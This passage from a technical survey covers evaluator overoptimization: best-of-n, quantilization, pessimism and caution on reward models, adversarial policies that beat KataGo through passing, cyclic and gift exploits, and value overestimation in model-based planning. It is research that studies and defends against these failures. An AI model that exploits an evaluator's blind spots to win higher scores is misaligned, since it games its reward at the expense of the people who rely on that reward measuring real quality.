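| Best-of-25 | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0% |
| Quantilization, q = 10% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Quantilization, q = 1% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 6 | 78% | 15% | 7% |
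| Pessimism, β = 0.03 | 92% | 8% | 0% |

Unlike best-of-n, the other three rules do not get worse as the sample grows, but they still depend on well-chosen settings. Quantilization does so well with q = 10% because correct answers happen to fill almost all of the top tenth.

Huang and colleagues tested pessimism on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with several small language models. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem and repeatedly drew subsets from them. When OASST, an OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, chose the answers, best-of-n accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With pessimism, both accuracy and proxy reward levelled off. The table shows the change in accuracy at 8,192 samples, relative to the base policy's accuracy. ArmoRM is a larger and better reward model than OASST.

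| Base policy | Best-of-n, OASST | Pessimism, OASST | Best-of-n, ArmoRM | Pessimism, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weak reward model, pessimism prevented the losses but gained little, and with the strong one it gave up some of the benefit. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but fixed n at 8,192. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n did about as well. Huang and colleagues had expected this, because answers in these tests are either right or wrong, which is the exception in their theory.

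They also plotted ArmoRM's scores for one typical problem. No wrong answer scored as high as the best correct ones, so a larger n could only help. Plotting a reward model's highest scores can show whether its top-scoring answers are correct.

### Caution

Yu and colleagues consider pessimism too conservative because it restrains the whole distribution, holding back every unusual output, good or bad. Their method, called caution, lowers the scores of individual outputs that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Planning methods can apply the same principle by taking the lowest of several value functions' estimates.

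A cautious selection method has to recognise unfamiliar outputs. Yu and colleagues train a small network on ordinary answers from the base policy to predict the reward model's internal activity at one layer. The network predicts well for text similar to its training data and badly for other text, so its squared prediction error measures how unfamiliar the text is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy reward and returns the output with the highest result. This reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a system for reaching states it can't yet predict.

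They trained the network only on GSM8K problems and tested it on three benchmarks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the answers, and the OASST reward model scored them. The table shows accuracy at n = 512, with the highest accuracy at any n in brackets.

| Score that picks the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
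| Reward model with caution | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Caution alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak. More surprisingly, choosing the most familiar answer regardless of its score (last row) worked almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding unfamiliar answers rather than from making better use of the reward model. The balance could change with a better reward model.

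What the network predicts also matters. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, caution alone reached 79.8% at n = 512 when the network predicted the reward model's activity, but 72.9% when it predicted the output of a random network, as the original curiosity technique does.

Caution adds only about as much computation as scoring each output a second time. It also needs a training run on ordinary outputs and a suitable weight for the penalty. It mainly assumes that the reward model is reliable on familiar outputs. If the base policy often makes a mistake that the reward model overrates, the mistake looks familiar and caution does nothing to stop it. It also penalizes correct answers that take an unusual approach. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear rewards. Unlike quantilization, however, caution sets no limit below n on how much more common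 a flaw can become.

### Win rate instead of average reward

Block, who co-wrote the pessimism and caution papers, has since questioned part of the case against best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the earlier theory measured the wrong things. Doubling every score changes a reward model's squared error but not which answer best-of-n picks. For advice or creative writing, people usually say only which of two answers they prefer, so nobody observes a true reward as a number.

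They instead measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected output is truly better than a random output from the base policy, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error, the share of random pairs that it ranks differently from the true reward, where a pair counts as half an error if only one of the two gives a tie. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by these measures, and that the alternative they propose can be arbitrarily better than the pessimism method of Huang and colleagues.

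A short calculation shows why best-of-n can do well here, and also why it can still fail. If there are no ties, the best of n samples beats another random sample on the proxy reward with probability n/(n + 1). Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely, so if the pairwise error is e, it can distort the win rate by at most n × e. The true win rate is therefore at least

n/(n + 1) − n × e

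With a pairwise error of 1%, this guarantees a win rate of 81% at n = 9, but the guarantee weakens as n grows further. With an error of 20%, the guaranteed win rate is below 50% for every n, which is too low to be useful. Raychev and colleagues' gold model disagreed with about 20% of human preferences.

Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n can overoptimize when n is too large. They propose penalizing selection that makes an output more than M times as likely as under the base policy, and they prove that this method's performance does not decay as n grows. Replacing the penalty with a strict limit of M would give quantilization with q = 1/M. As with the other remedies, the operator has to choose the strength of the penalty.

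The two theories are compatible because they use different assumptions and measures of success. Win rate doesn't measure how bad the worst outputs are. Suppose one method returns an excellent answer 90% of the time and a disastrous one 10% of the time, while another always returns an answer better than 80% of the base policy's outputs. The first has the higher win rate, about 90% against 80%, but a lower average reward if its disastrous answers are bad enough. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of average true reward. Their win-rate result is therefore reassuring for a chatbot whose worst answers are unhelpful, but much less reassuring for a system whose rare failures do serious damage.

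## Tree search in Go and the opponents that beat it

Unlike a reward model, which scores finished answers, the evaluator in a game program scores games that are still in progress. Tree search looks ahead, so scores from later positions can correct a bad score for the current one. Go is a good place to measure how well this works because an operator can set the exact amount of search, every finished game has a definite winner, and researchers have trained opponents to reach positions that a program misjudges.

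### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Most versions of the rules forbid any move that would recreate an earlier board position, a restriction called the superko rule.

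A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring that computer programs use, each player then gets one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection surrounded only by their stones, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. Human players first agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before scoring. Computer rules remove very few dead stones, so a hopeless stone inside the opponent's territory can still lower the opponent's score.

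### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, published by David Wu in 2019, is an open-source Go program. Its neural network has two outputs, called heads, which share most of the network. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move and serves as the base policy when KataGo plays without search. The value head, which is the evaluator, estimates the chance of winning from a position. KataGo trains on games against itself. The policy head learns to imitate the results of KataGo's search, and the value head learns to predict the winner.

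The search itself is Monte Carlo tree search. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, describe the version in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design KataGo follows. The search builds a tree in which each node is a position s and each branch is a move a. For every move it stores the policy head's probability P(s,a), the number of visits N(s,a) and the average score Q(s,a) of the positions examined after that move. Each visit has four steps:

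1. Selection: starting from the current position, the search follows the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a) at each node until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. On the opponent's turns, it counts scores from the opponent's side.
2. Expansion: the search adds the new position to the tree, and the policy head supplies a probability for each legal move there.
3. Evaluation: the value head scores the new position. If the game is over, the actual result takes the place of this estimate.
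4. Back-up: the search returns along the path it took, adds one visit to each move on it and includes the new score in each average.

The second term in the selection rule is

U(s,a) = c × P(s,a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the constant c controls how widely the search explores. U is large for moves that the policy head favours and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. After a fixed number of visits, the program usually plays the most visited move.

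Under this rule, if the value head scores all moves equally, so that every move has the same Q, the search always picks the move with the largest P/(1 + N). Visits end up roughly in proportion to P, and the most visited move is the one the policy head already ranked highest. Search can change the decision only if it finds a difference in scores somewhere in the tree.

In ordinary play, search usually corrects the learned policy's flaws. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played at the level of a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it used more than 128 visits per move. The paper's figures for an earlier KataGo network imply that each doubling of visits adds about 150 Elo points, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

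### Training an opponent to exploit KataGo

Wang and colleagues call the program under attack the victim and the network they trained to beat it the adversary. They could run the victim's network on any position but did not use its internal parameters. The adversary played many games against a frozen copy of the victim and learned only from its own moves. It also used tree search. On the victim's turns, the search sampled a move from the victim's policy head, whereas ordinary search assumes that both players choose moves the same way.

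An untrained network would lose every game to a strong victim and learn little. The researchers therefore first trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo and moved to a harder victim whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's, and it normally used 600 visits per move.

The method produced two adversaries, both poor Go players. A novice on the research team beat both. The stronger one played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. They beat KataGo by reaching positions that it evaluates incorrectly and that almost never arise between good players.

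### The passing exploit

The first adversary trained only against victims without search. Its training took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary then won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network without search.

The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. Human players would call those stones dead and award KataGo a huge win. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the adversary's stones still inside most of KataGo's territory, which therefore scores nothing. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value head always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its final move. It predicted an average lead of 134 points, but the game ended one move later with KataGo losing by an average of 86.

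KataGo was probably not following human conventions, because Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play and the games used the scoring rules most common in its training.

A little search stopped this exploit. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when the victim used 8 visits. A more compute-intensive version of the adversary, which simulated the victim's search as well as its policy, won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. Neither version could exploit a victim with 32 visits. Without search, an older KataGo network lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves. Four visits made it much harder to beat.

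Search works well here because the opponent can punish the pass immediately by passing too, which ends the game. The search only has to try that one reply to replace the value head's mistaken estimate with the actual score.

But a similar exploit has worked against far more search. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an opponent against their own copy of AlphaZero, and it also learned to win through the end-of-game scoring. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. They estimate that with 800 visits, AlphaZero played at a level between the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman.

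Timbers and colleagues traced the failure through the search tree. The policy head gave passing such a low probability that the search did not explore it until the very end of the game. The value head then scored passing as a certain win. In one case the search correctly lowered this estimate to 0.23, on a scale where 1 is a win and 0 a loss, but passing had already collected so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway.

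Averaging slows such corrections. If a move's first 1,000 visits average 0.99, it takes another 980 visits scoring 0 to bring the average down to 0.5. The adversary of Timbers and colleagues also trained against victims that used search, while the passing adversary against KataGo trained only against victims that did not. The quick failure of the KataGo exploit may therefore make this kind of flaw look easier to fix than it is.

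Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the flaw directly by banning KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the ban created a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up these positions and beat the repaired program, although it lost to the original.

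### The cyclic exploit

With the ban in place, Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against victims with up to 131,072 visits. Training it took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training computation. This adversary first builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then gradually encloses the ring and fills its liberties until it can capture all of it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, a move that most amateurs would find.

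The value head typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring. The table shows results against the 2022 network without the passing ban.

| Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
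| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Going from 4,096 to 10 million visits takes 11.25 doublings, so the win rate fell by about 2.2 percentage points per doubling. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 69–91% and 58–84%, so the difference between them could be chance. These two tests also ran many parts of the search in parallel, which tends to make play slightly weaker for a given number of visits.

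Win percentages understate changes near 100%, so odds are a fairer measure. The adversary's odds of winning fell from 36 to 1 when the victim used 4,096 visits to 2.6 to 1 when it used 10 million. The victim gained about 41 Elo points per doubling of visits, a little over a quarter of what a doubling gains in ordinary play.

These results are too sparse to show how much search would make the match even. An even match would take about 9 billion visits if the win rate kept falling in a straight line, or about 160 million if the odds kept shrinking at a constant rate. Both are impractical, since 10 million visits already take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

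People can use the exploit too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat almost anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong program, when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

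The adversary itself did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 4% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. The human results are therefore better evidence that these programs share the flaw. A person could adapt the general idea to a new opponent, while the adversary kept predicting KataGo's replies.

### Why looking ahead repairs so little

At any practical number of visits, most of the positions that tree search examines are unfinished, and the value head has to score them. Errors in the network would stop mattering only with unlimited visits, when the search could follow every line of play to the end of the game. If the value head overrates the ring in nearly all of the unfinished positions, averaging thousands of scores leaves the error in place. The policy head also fails against the cyclic adversary, losing every game when it plays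 alone. As long as every move looks like a win, the visits mostly follow the policy head's preferences, so a move that would prevent the loss gets few visits if the policy head gives it a low probability.

The ring shape itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues constructed pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The difference broke the ring but changed the score by at most a point and left the best next move the same. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information about liberties around the ring but cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties several times and evaluates the ring as safe.

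Search can discover the danger only if it follows a line close enough to the capture for the value head's estimate to change. Longer lines are harder to search because the number of possible continuations grows quickly with each move. In 25 games that the adversary won against a victim with 10 million visits, the last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture. In 25 wins against victims with fewer visits, the average was 6.4 moves. The adversary probably learned during training to set deeper traps for victims that searched more.

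To measure how much search KataGo needs to escape, the team's Go expert picked ten decisive positions from games it had lost with 1,600 visits. The researchers then ran KataGo on these positions with more search.

| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

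This is the best evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement of these positions. The adversary's win rate could also fall for other reasons, for example because more search leads KataGo to build fewer rings or makes its moves harder to predict. The test rules these out because the ring is already on the board and the adversary plays no further part.

The positions came from an earlier version of the adversary, trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. Later traps were harder. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits on each. It still chose a losing move in all five. Because a large search had already failed in these positions, they do not show how often a billion visits would fail in general.

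Some of KataGo's wins also came from the adversary's mistakes. The adversary usually modeled KataGo as playing without search, so it sometimes delayed a capture and gave KataGo time to escape. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those losses it had a winning position at some point. When it simulated part of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%, so the measured decline partly reflects a weakness in the attack.

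### When the policy and value heads disagree

Search can also hide a network's flaws without removing them. AlphaZero's training rewards accurate policy and value predictions separately and doesn't require the two to agree. Grupen and colleagues studied the effect in games small enough for a computer to solve completely. In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero with search soon played perfectly, but its value head confidently predicted the wrong winner in about 4% of all legal positions. The worst errors came in positions that were rare or absent in training.

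In many positions, the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. To measure this disagreement, Grupen and colleagues used the value head to score the positions one move ahead and converted those scores into move probabilities. They then calculated the KL divergence between AlphaZero's usual move probabilities and those derived from the value head.

In tests on larger games, a trained AlphaZero played 100,000 games against itself while forced to take the moves it considered worst. In Connect Four, this led it to more than 50,000 different endgame positions with large value errors. Search normally hides these errors by keeping the program away from those positions, but an opponent can steer it into them.

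Grupen and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how they trained the program. It sometimes had to choose moves using only its value head, which pushed the two heads towards agreement. It also trained on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions, chosen because their value estimates differed most from those of the originals. On the difficult Connect Four positions, these changes cut disagreement by 56% and value error by 45%. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis that covers the same experiments, reports that the new method also produced a much better policy when the program played without search.

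They suggest such flaws may underlie the exploits in Go, but did not test Go. Their finding about rare positions fits the cyclic exploit well, since rings seldom occur in normal games. Disagreement between the heads is a less likely explanation. Search has some chance of correcting one head when the other is right, but on rings both heads fail together.

### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the flaw from the network itself, and trained new adversaries against each defended program. All three defences coped with the original cyclic adversary, but each lost to a new one.

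Wu began the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Within about five months, the original adversary's win rate dropped from 100% to 6% against a new network playing without search. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against that network at 4,096 visits.

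Tseng and colleagues attacked newer networks. Against one from December 2023, they found another cyclic attack and a different kind of attack, the gift exploit. In the gift exploit, KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two KataGo stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position. As a result, a dead adversary group comes back to life, and KataGo's position collapses. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with the superko rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

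Wu added examples of both attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older adversary for 293 GPU-days. It learned to build a larger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

The second defence automated this arms race over nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, mixing in ordinary games to preserve its general skill, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. After each round, KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary if it had at least 16 visits, but the adversary from the ninth round still won 42% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. The defence also left KataGo weaker than the original 2022 network, which won 66% of games between the two at 4,096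 visits each.

The third defence used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. Convolutional networks combine information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might cause the trouble with large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer to play at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits. The original cyclic adversary, without any new training, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not the only cause. The researchers suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

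The table compares the attacks. Attack cost is the computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier version it started from, as a percentage of the computation used to train the victim. Dashes mark missing figures. Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation, so their figure for the original attack is 10%, not 14%.

| Defence | Attack | Attack cost | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
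|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| Ring positions (December 2023) | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Ring positions (December 2023) | New cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Ring and gift positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
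| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The transformer's figure is so high because its training was short and the original adversary's was long. Retraining the adversary took less computation than training the transformer.

Defending against a known attack took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114. But each defence barely extended to the next variation. A human player who can deal with one of these rings can deal with the rest, whereas KataGo's network had to learn each version almost separately.

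The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger networks that month, and Tseng and colleagues did not test them.

### A slow defence or a special case

Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes Go programs more robust but cannot make them fully robust on its own. The later attacks support this. By the same calculation as before, the December 2023 network gained about 70 Elo points from each doubling of visits between 4,096 and 65,536, the May 2024 network gained 37, and the network from the nine rounds gained 30, all well below the 150 or so in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues similarly found that a defended program needs more extra search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself.

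Extra search helps much more against some exploits than others. The win rate of the separately trained attack in the table fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and the gift exploit also lost much of its effect. But the ninth-round adversary and the one with the larger ring still won often at 65,536 visits, though they had trained only against victims with at most 512 or 1,024. An operator who finds that search defeats one adversary therefore learns little about whether it will defeat the next. The attacker also has an advantage in compute, because the adversary needs to be trained only once, while the defender has to run the extra search on every move.

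The Go results may exaggerate the problem. The adversaries could play millions of games against a victim that never changed and query its network whenever they liked, which few opponents outside research can do. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before. The positions that expose them hardly ever come up unless an opponent steers the game towards them. The result may also not extend to other board games. Timbers and colleagues exploited an early version of their chess program but failed against later ones. They think this was because their adversary never won a game to learn from, so the failure does not show that the later versions were sound.

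Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most settings. The program is far better than any human, its opponent can only make legal moves, and its training consists entirely of playing against an opponent. A language model has none of these advantages to the same degree. However, a Go program has to make a move, so it can't improve its robustness by refusing a suspicious request or asking a person for help, as some other programs can.

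Search did not amplify the cyclic flaw in these experiments, whatever it does in other domains. The adversary won most often when KataGo did not search, and its measured win rate fell with every large increase in KataGo's visits. Search corrected the flaw slowly because the evaluator shared it. The correction was quick only where a short line of play led to a result that the rules of Go could decide.

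## Planning with learned models and training on what search finds

A Go program has the rules of the game, so every position it looks ahead to could really arise. A robot has no such rules for its environment, so it needs a learned model to predict what each action will lead to. Errors in either that model or the value function can lead search to choose bad actions. Recent experiments suggest that errors in the value function do more harm, partly because these systems are also trained on the actions that search selects.

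### Planning inside a learned model

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied planning for simulated robots. At each moment, the planner samples many short sequences of actions, some random and some from the base policy. For each sequence, the learned model predicts the states and rewards that would follow. After N steps the simulation stops, and the value function estimates the reward still to come. The score of a plan is

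r_0 + γ × r_1 + … + γ^(N−1) × r_(N−1) + γ^N × Q(s_N, π(s_N))

Here r_t is the predicted reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is the value function's estimate of future reward after action a in state s, and π(s) is the action the base policy would choose there. The planner samples new plans around the best ones and repeats this several times. It then carries out only the first action of a high-scoring plan and plans again from the new state.

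These planners usually look only about three steps ahead, partly because the model's prediction errors accumulate. Chang and colleagues demonstrate another reason with an example in which both the model and the value function are perfect.

An agent moves along a chain of states with 10 possible actions in each. One action moves it forward, and the other nine lead to a dead end. Only the end of the chain gives a reward. A plan of n random actions avoids the dead end with probability 1/10^n, so the chance that m plans include at least one good one is

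1 − (1 − 1/10^n)^m

If an agent has 10 actions at each step and only one plan is good, 1,000 randomly sampled plans have a 63% chance of including it when plans are three steps long, 10% at four steps and about 1 in 10 million at ten. A better model would not help at ten steps, because the planner samples only 1,000 of 10 billion possible plans and would almost never include the good one. The agent could instead use its perfect value function to compare all 10 actions and take the best one.

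Drawing plans from a good base policy makes this problem much smaller. If the policy chooses the right action half the time, a ten-step plan is right 1 time in 1,024, and a sample of 1,000 plans includes a right one 62% of the time. Coverage therefore limits planning as it limits best-of-n, and it shrinks with each added step.

### The same planner with opposite effects

Chang and colleagues next compared two learning methods with similar networks and training objectives. TD-MPC2 uses a planner to choose its actions. MR.Q also learns a model, but only to give its networks a useful description of each state, and its policy chooses actions directly. The researchers added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2, then trained all four versions on 17 simulated tasks.

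Planning improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of the 17 tasks and MR.Q on only one. On a task scored out of 1,000 in which a humanoid has to stand up, planning raised TD-MPC2's score by 234 points and lowered MR.Q's by 757. Model accuracy does not explain the difference. MR.Q's model predicted the next three states more accurately than TD-MPC2's on 13 of the tasks, and its predictions of a plan's total value were also more accurate on most of them.

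The planner acted throughout training, so it also determined which experiences the value function learned from. Chang and colleagues argue that this caused the damage.

### How search inflates value estimates

Both methods train the value function on recorded steps. Each record contains a state s, the action a that the agent took, the reward r and the next state s′. Training moves the estimate for (s, a) towards the target

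r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

The target is calculated as if the base policy will choose the next action. If the planner is in control, it may choose a different action in s′. The records may then contain no outcome for the policy's action there, in which case the value function has to extrapolate from other data.

Some value estimates are too high and others too low, but the errors do not cancel out, because training pushes the policy towards actions with high estimated values. The policy therefore tends to settle on actions that the value function overrates. The overestimate then enters the training target for the previous state, and later updates carry it further back. The planner scores the final state of each simulation with the same value function, so it also favours plans that lead to overrated states.

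An agent that acts from its own policy has some protection against this, because it eventually tries the overrated action, gets a lower reward than expected and lowers the estimate. When the planner chooses the actions, the agent may never try that one. Using search to choose the actions in the targets would remove the mismatch, but it would require a separate search for each of the 256 records in a typical training batch.

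Chang and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing value estimates with the rewards the agents obtained. Adding the planner to MR.Q caused overestimation on nearly every task. The one task where planning helped MR.Q had the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its errors remained large on the five tasks where it did better without planning. These results show only a correlation, but changing the value function is a more direct test.

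### Taking the minimum over several value functions

The remedy is to train 10 value functions and use the lowest of their estimates. On familiar actions, all 10 have learned from similar data and roughly agree, so the minimum is close to any one of them. On unfamiliar actions, they have little data to go on and often disagree, so the minimum is much lower than a typical estimate. Pessimistic selection applies the same kind of caution to text answers.

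For example, suppose the planner compares one familiar plan truly worth 1 with 100 unfamiliar plans truly worth 0. The value estimates have independent normal errors, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar plan and 1 for the others. If the planner uses a single value function, the highest-scoring unfamiliar plan gets about 2.5 and wins. If it uses the minimum of 10 value functions, the highest-scoring unfamiliar plan gets about −0.3, and the familiar plan wins with about 0.85.

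Taking the minimum of the 10 value functions works only if their errors are at least partly independent. If all 10 overrate the same plan, the minimum overrates it too.

Chang and colleagues built this remedy into a version of MR.Q called MRS.Q. It uses the minimum both to compute the training targets and to score the end of a plan during planning. They tested it on more than 50 tasks from four sets of benchmarks, with the same settings throughout. In the table, Gym scores are relative to those of an older algorithm, and the others are in thousands of points.

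| Method | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no planning | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planning | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On three of the four benchmarks, MRS.Q had the highest average of the methods tested. Its gain over MR.Q without planning is large on HumanoidBench, where the robots are most complex, and small on Gym. On DeepMind Control, planning still lowers the score slightly despite the remedy.

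MRS.Q also includes a few smaller changes, but the value functions account for much of the improvement. Using 2 value functions instead of 10 lowered the score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands, while using 20 made little difference. Keeping the minimum in training but using the average in planning lowered the scores by 0.33 and 0.19 on the same benchmarks, so both uses of the minimum matter. All the tests were simulations with three-step plans.

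### Training the policy to imitate search

Training the policy to choose the same actions as the planner would also reduce the mismatch. Chang and colleagues decided against this because the planner's choices changed much faster during training than the policy's, which made them an unstable target. Three methods that pull the policy towards the planner scored below MRS.Q on three of the four benchmarks, though two of these methods beat it on DeepMind Control.

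In board games, however, imitating search is the main way programs such as AlphaZero improve. Training makes the policy head's probability for each move match that move's share of the search's visits. The next search starts from this better policy and can improve on it again.

AlphaZero's selection rule shows how quickly training on search results can change a policy. Suppose the policy head gives move A a probability of 90% and move B 10%, but search consistently finds average scores of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. With 100 visits and the exploration constant c set to 1, about 60% of the visits go to B. If the policy head learns to match the visit shares exactly after each search, B gets about 86% of the visits in the second search and about 96% in the third. After training on the third search, the policy strongly prefers B even without search.

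If the value head overrates B, the same three rounds teach the policy a mistake. AlphaZero has some protection because its value head learns from the actual winners of its games, so a bad move that becomes common will usually start losing games. But self-play can correct errors only in positions it reaches, and KataGo's cyclic flaw survived self-play.

Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) found in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* that imitating search can also help robots. They started with a policy that had learned from human demonstrations and often couldn't recover from its own mistakes. Their system, SAILOR, searches inside a learned model for small corrections to the policy's plan. A reward model scores the predicted states by how closely they resemble those in the demonstrations. The system periodically trains the base policy on the corrected actions.

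SAILOR outperformed the base policy on all 12 simulated manipulation tasks. In further tests, a policy trained on up to 10 times as many demonstrations did worse than SAILOR. Training on the corrections from search improved performance. Using eight times as many samples in the search did not reduce performance, which Jain and colleagues call robustness to reward hacking, meaning that search did not find plans that scored well but failed.

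Several parts of the design probably helped. The search makes only local changes to the policy's plan, the system keeps retraining the reward model to recognise its latest mistakes, and a plan's score drops when the system's five value functions disagree. The result therefore doesn't show that an evaluator would withstand the same amount of search without retraining.

### Fine-tuning on the best of n

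For language models, the simplest way to imitate search is to train the model on its own best-of-n answers. Sessa and colleagues developed BOND to make a policy match the best-of-n distribution. If training succeeds, one sample from the new policy is as good as the best of n from the old one, but it also has the same flaws, because the policy has learned the evaluator's preferences.

Repeating the process multiplies the effect. Applying best-of-n twice is equivalent to taking the best of n² samples, so K rounds of perfect imitation with the same evaluator are equivalent to taking the best of n^K samples. The table tracks a flaw that initially appears in 1 of 10,000 answers and always gets the highest score, with n = 16 in each round.

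| Rounds of training | Equivalent samples from the original policy | Share of answers with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 16 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 256 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 34% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 99.9% |

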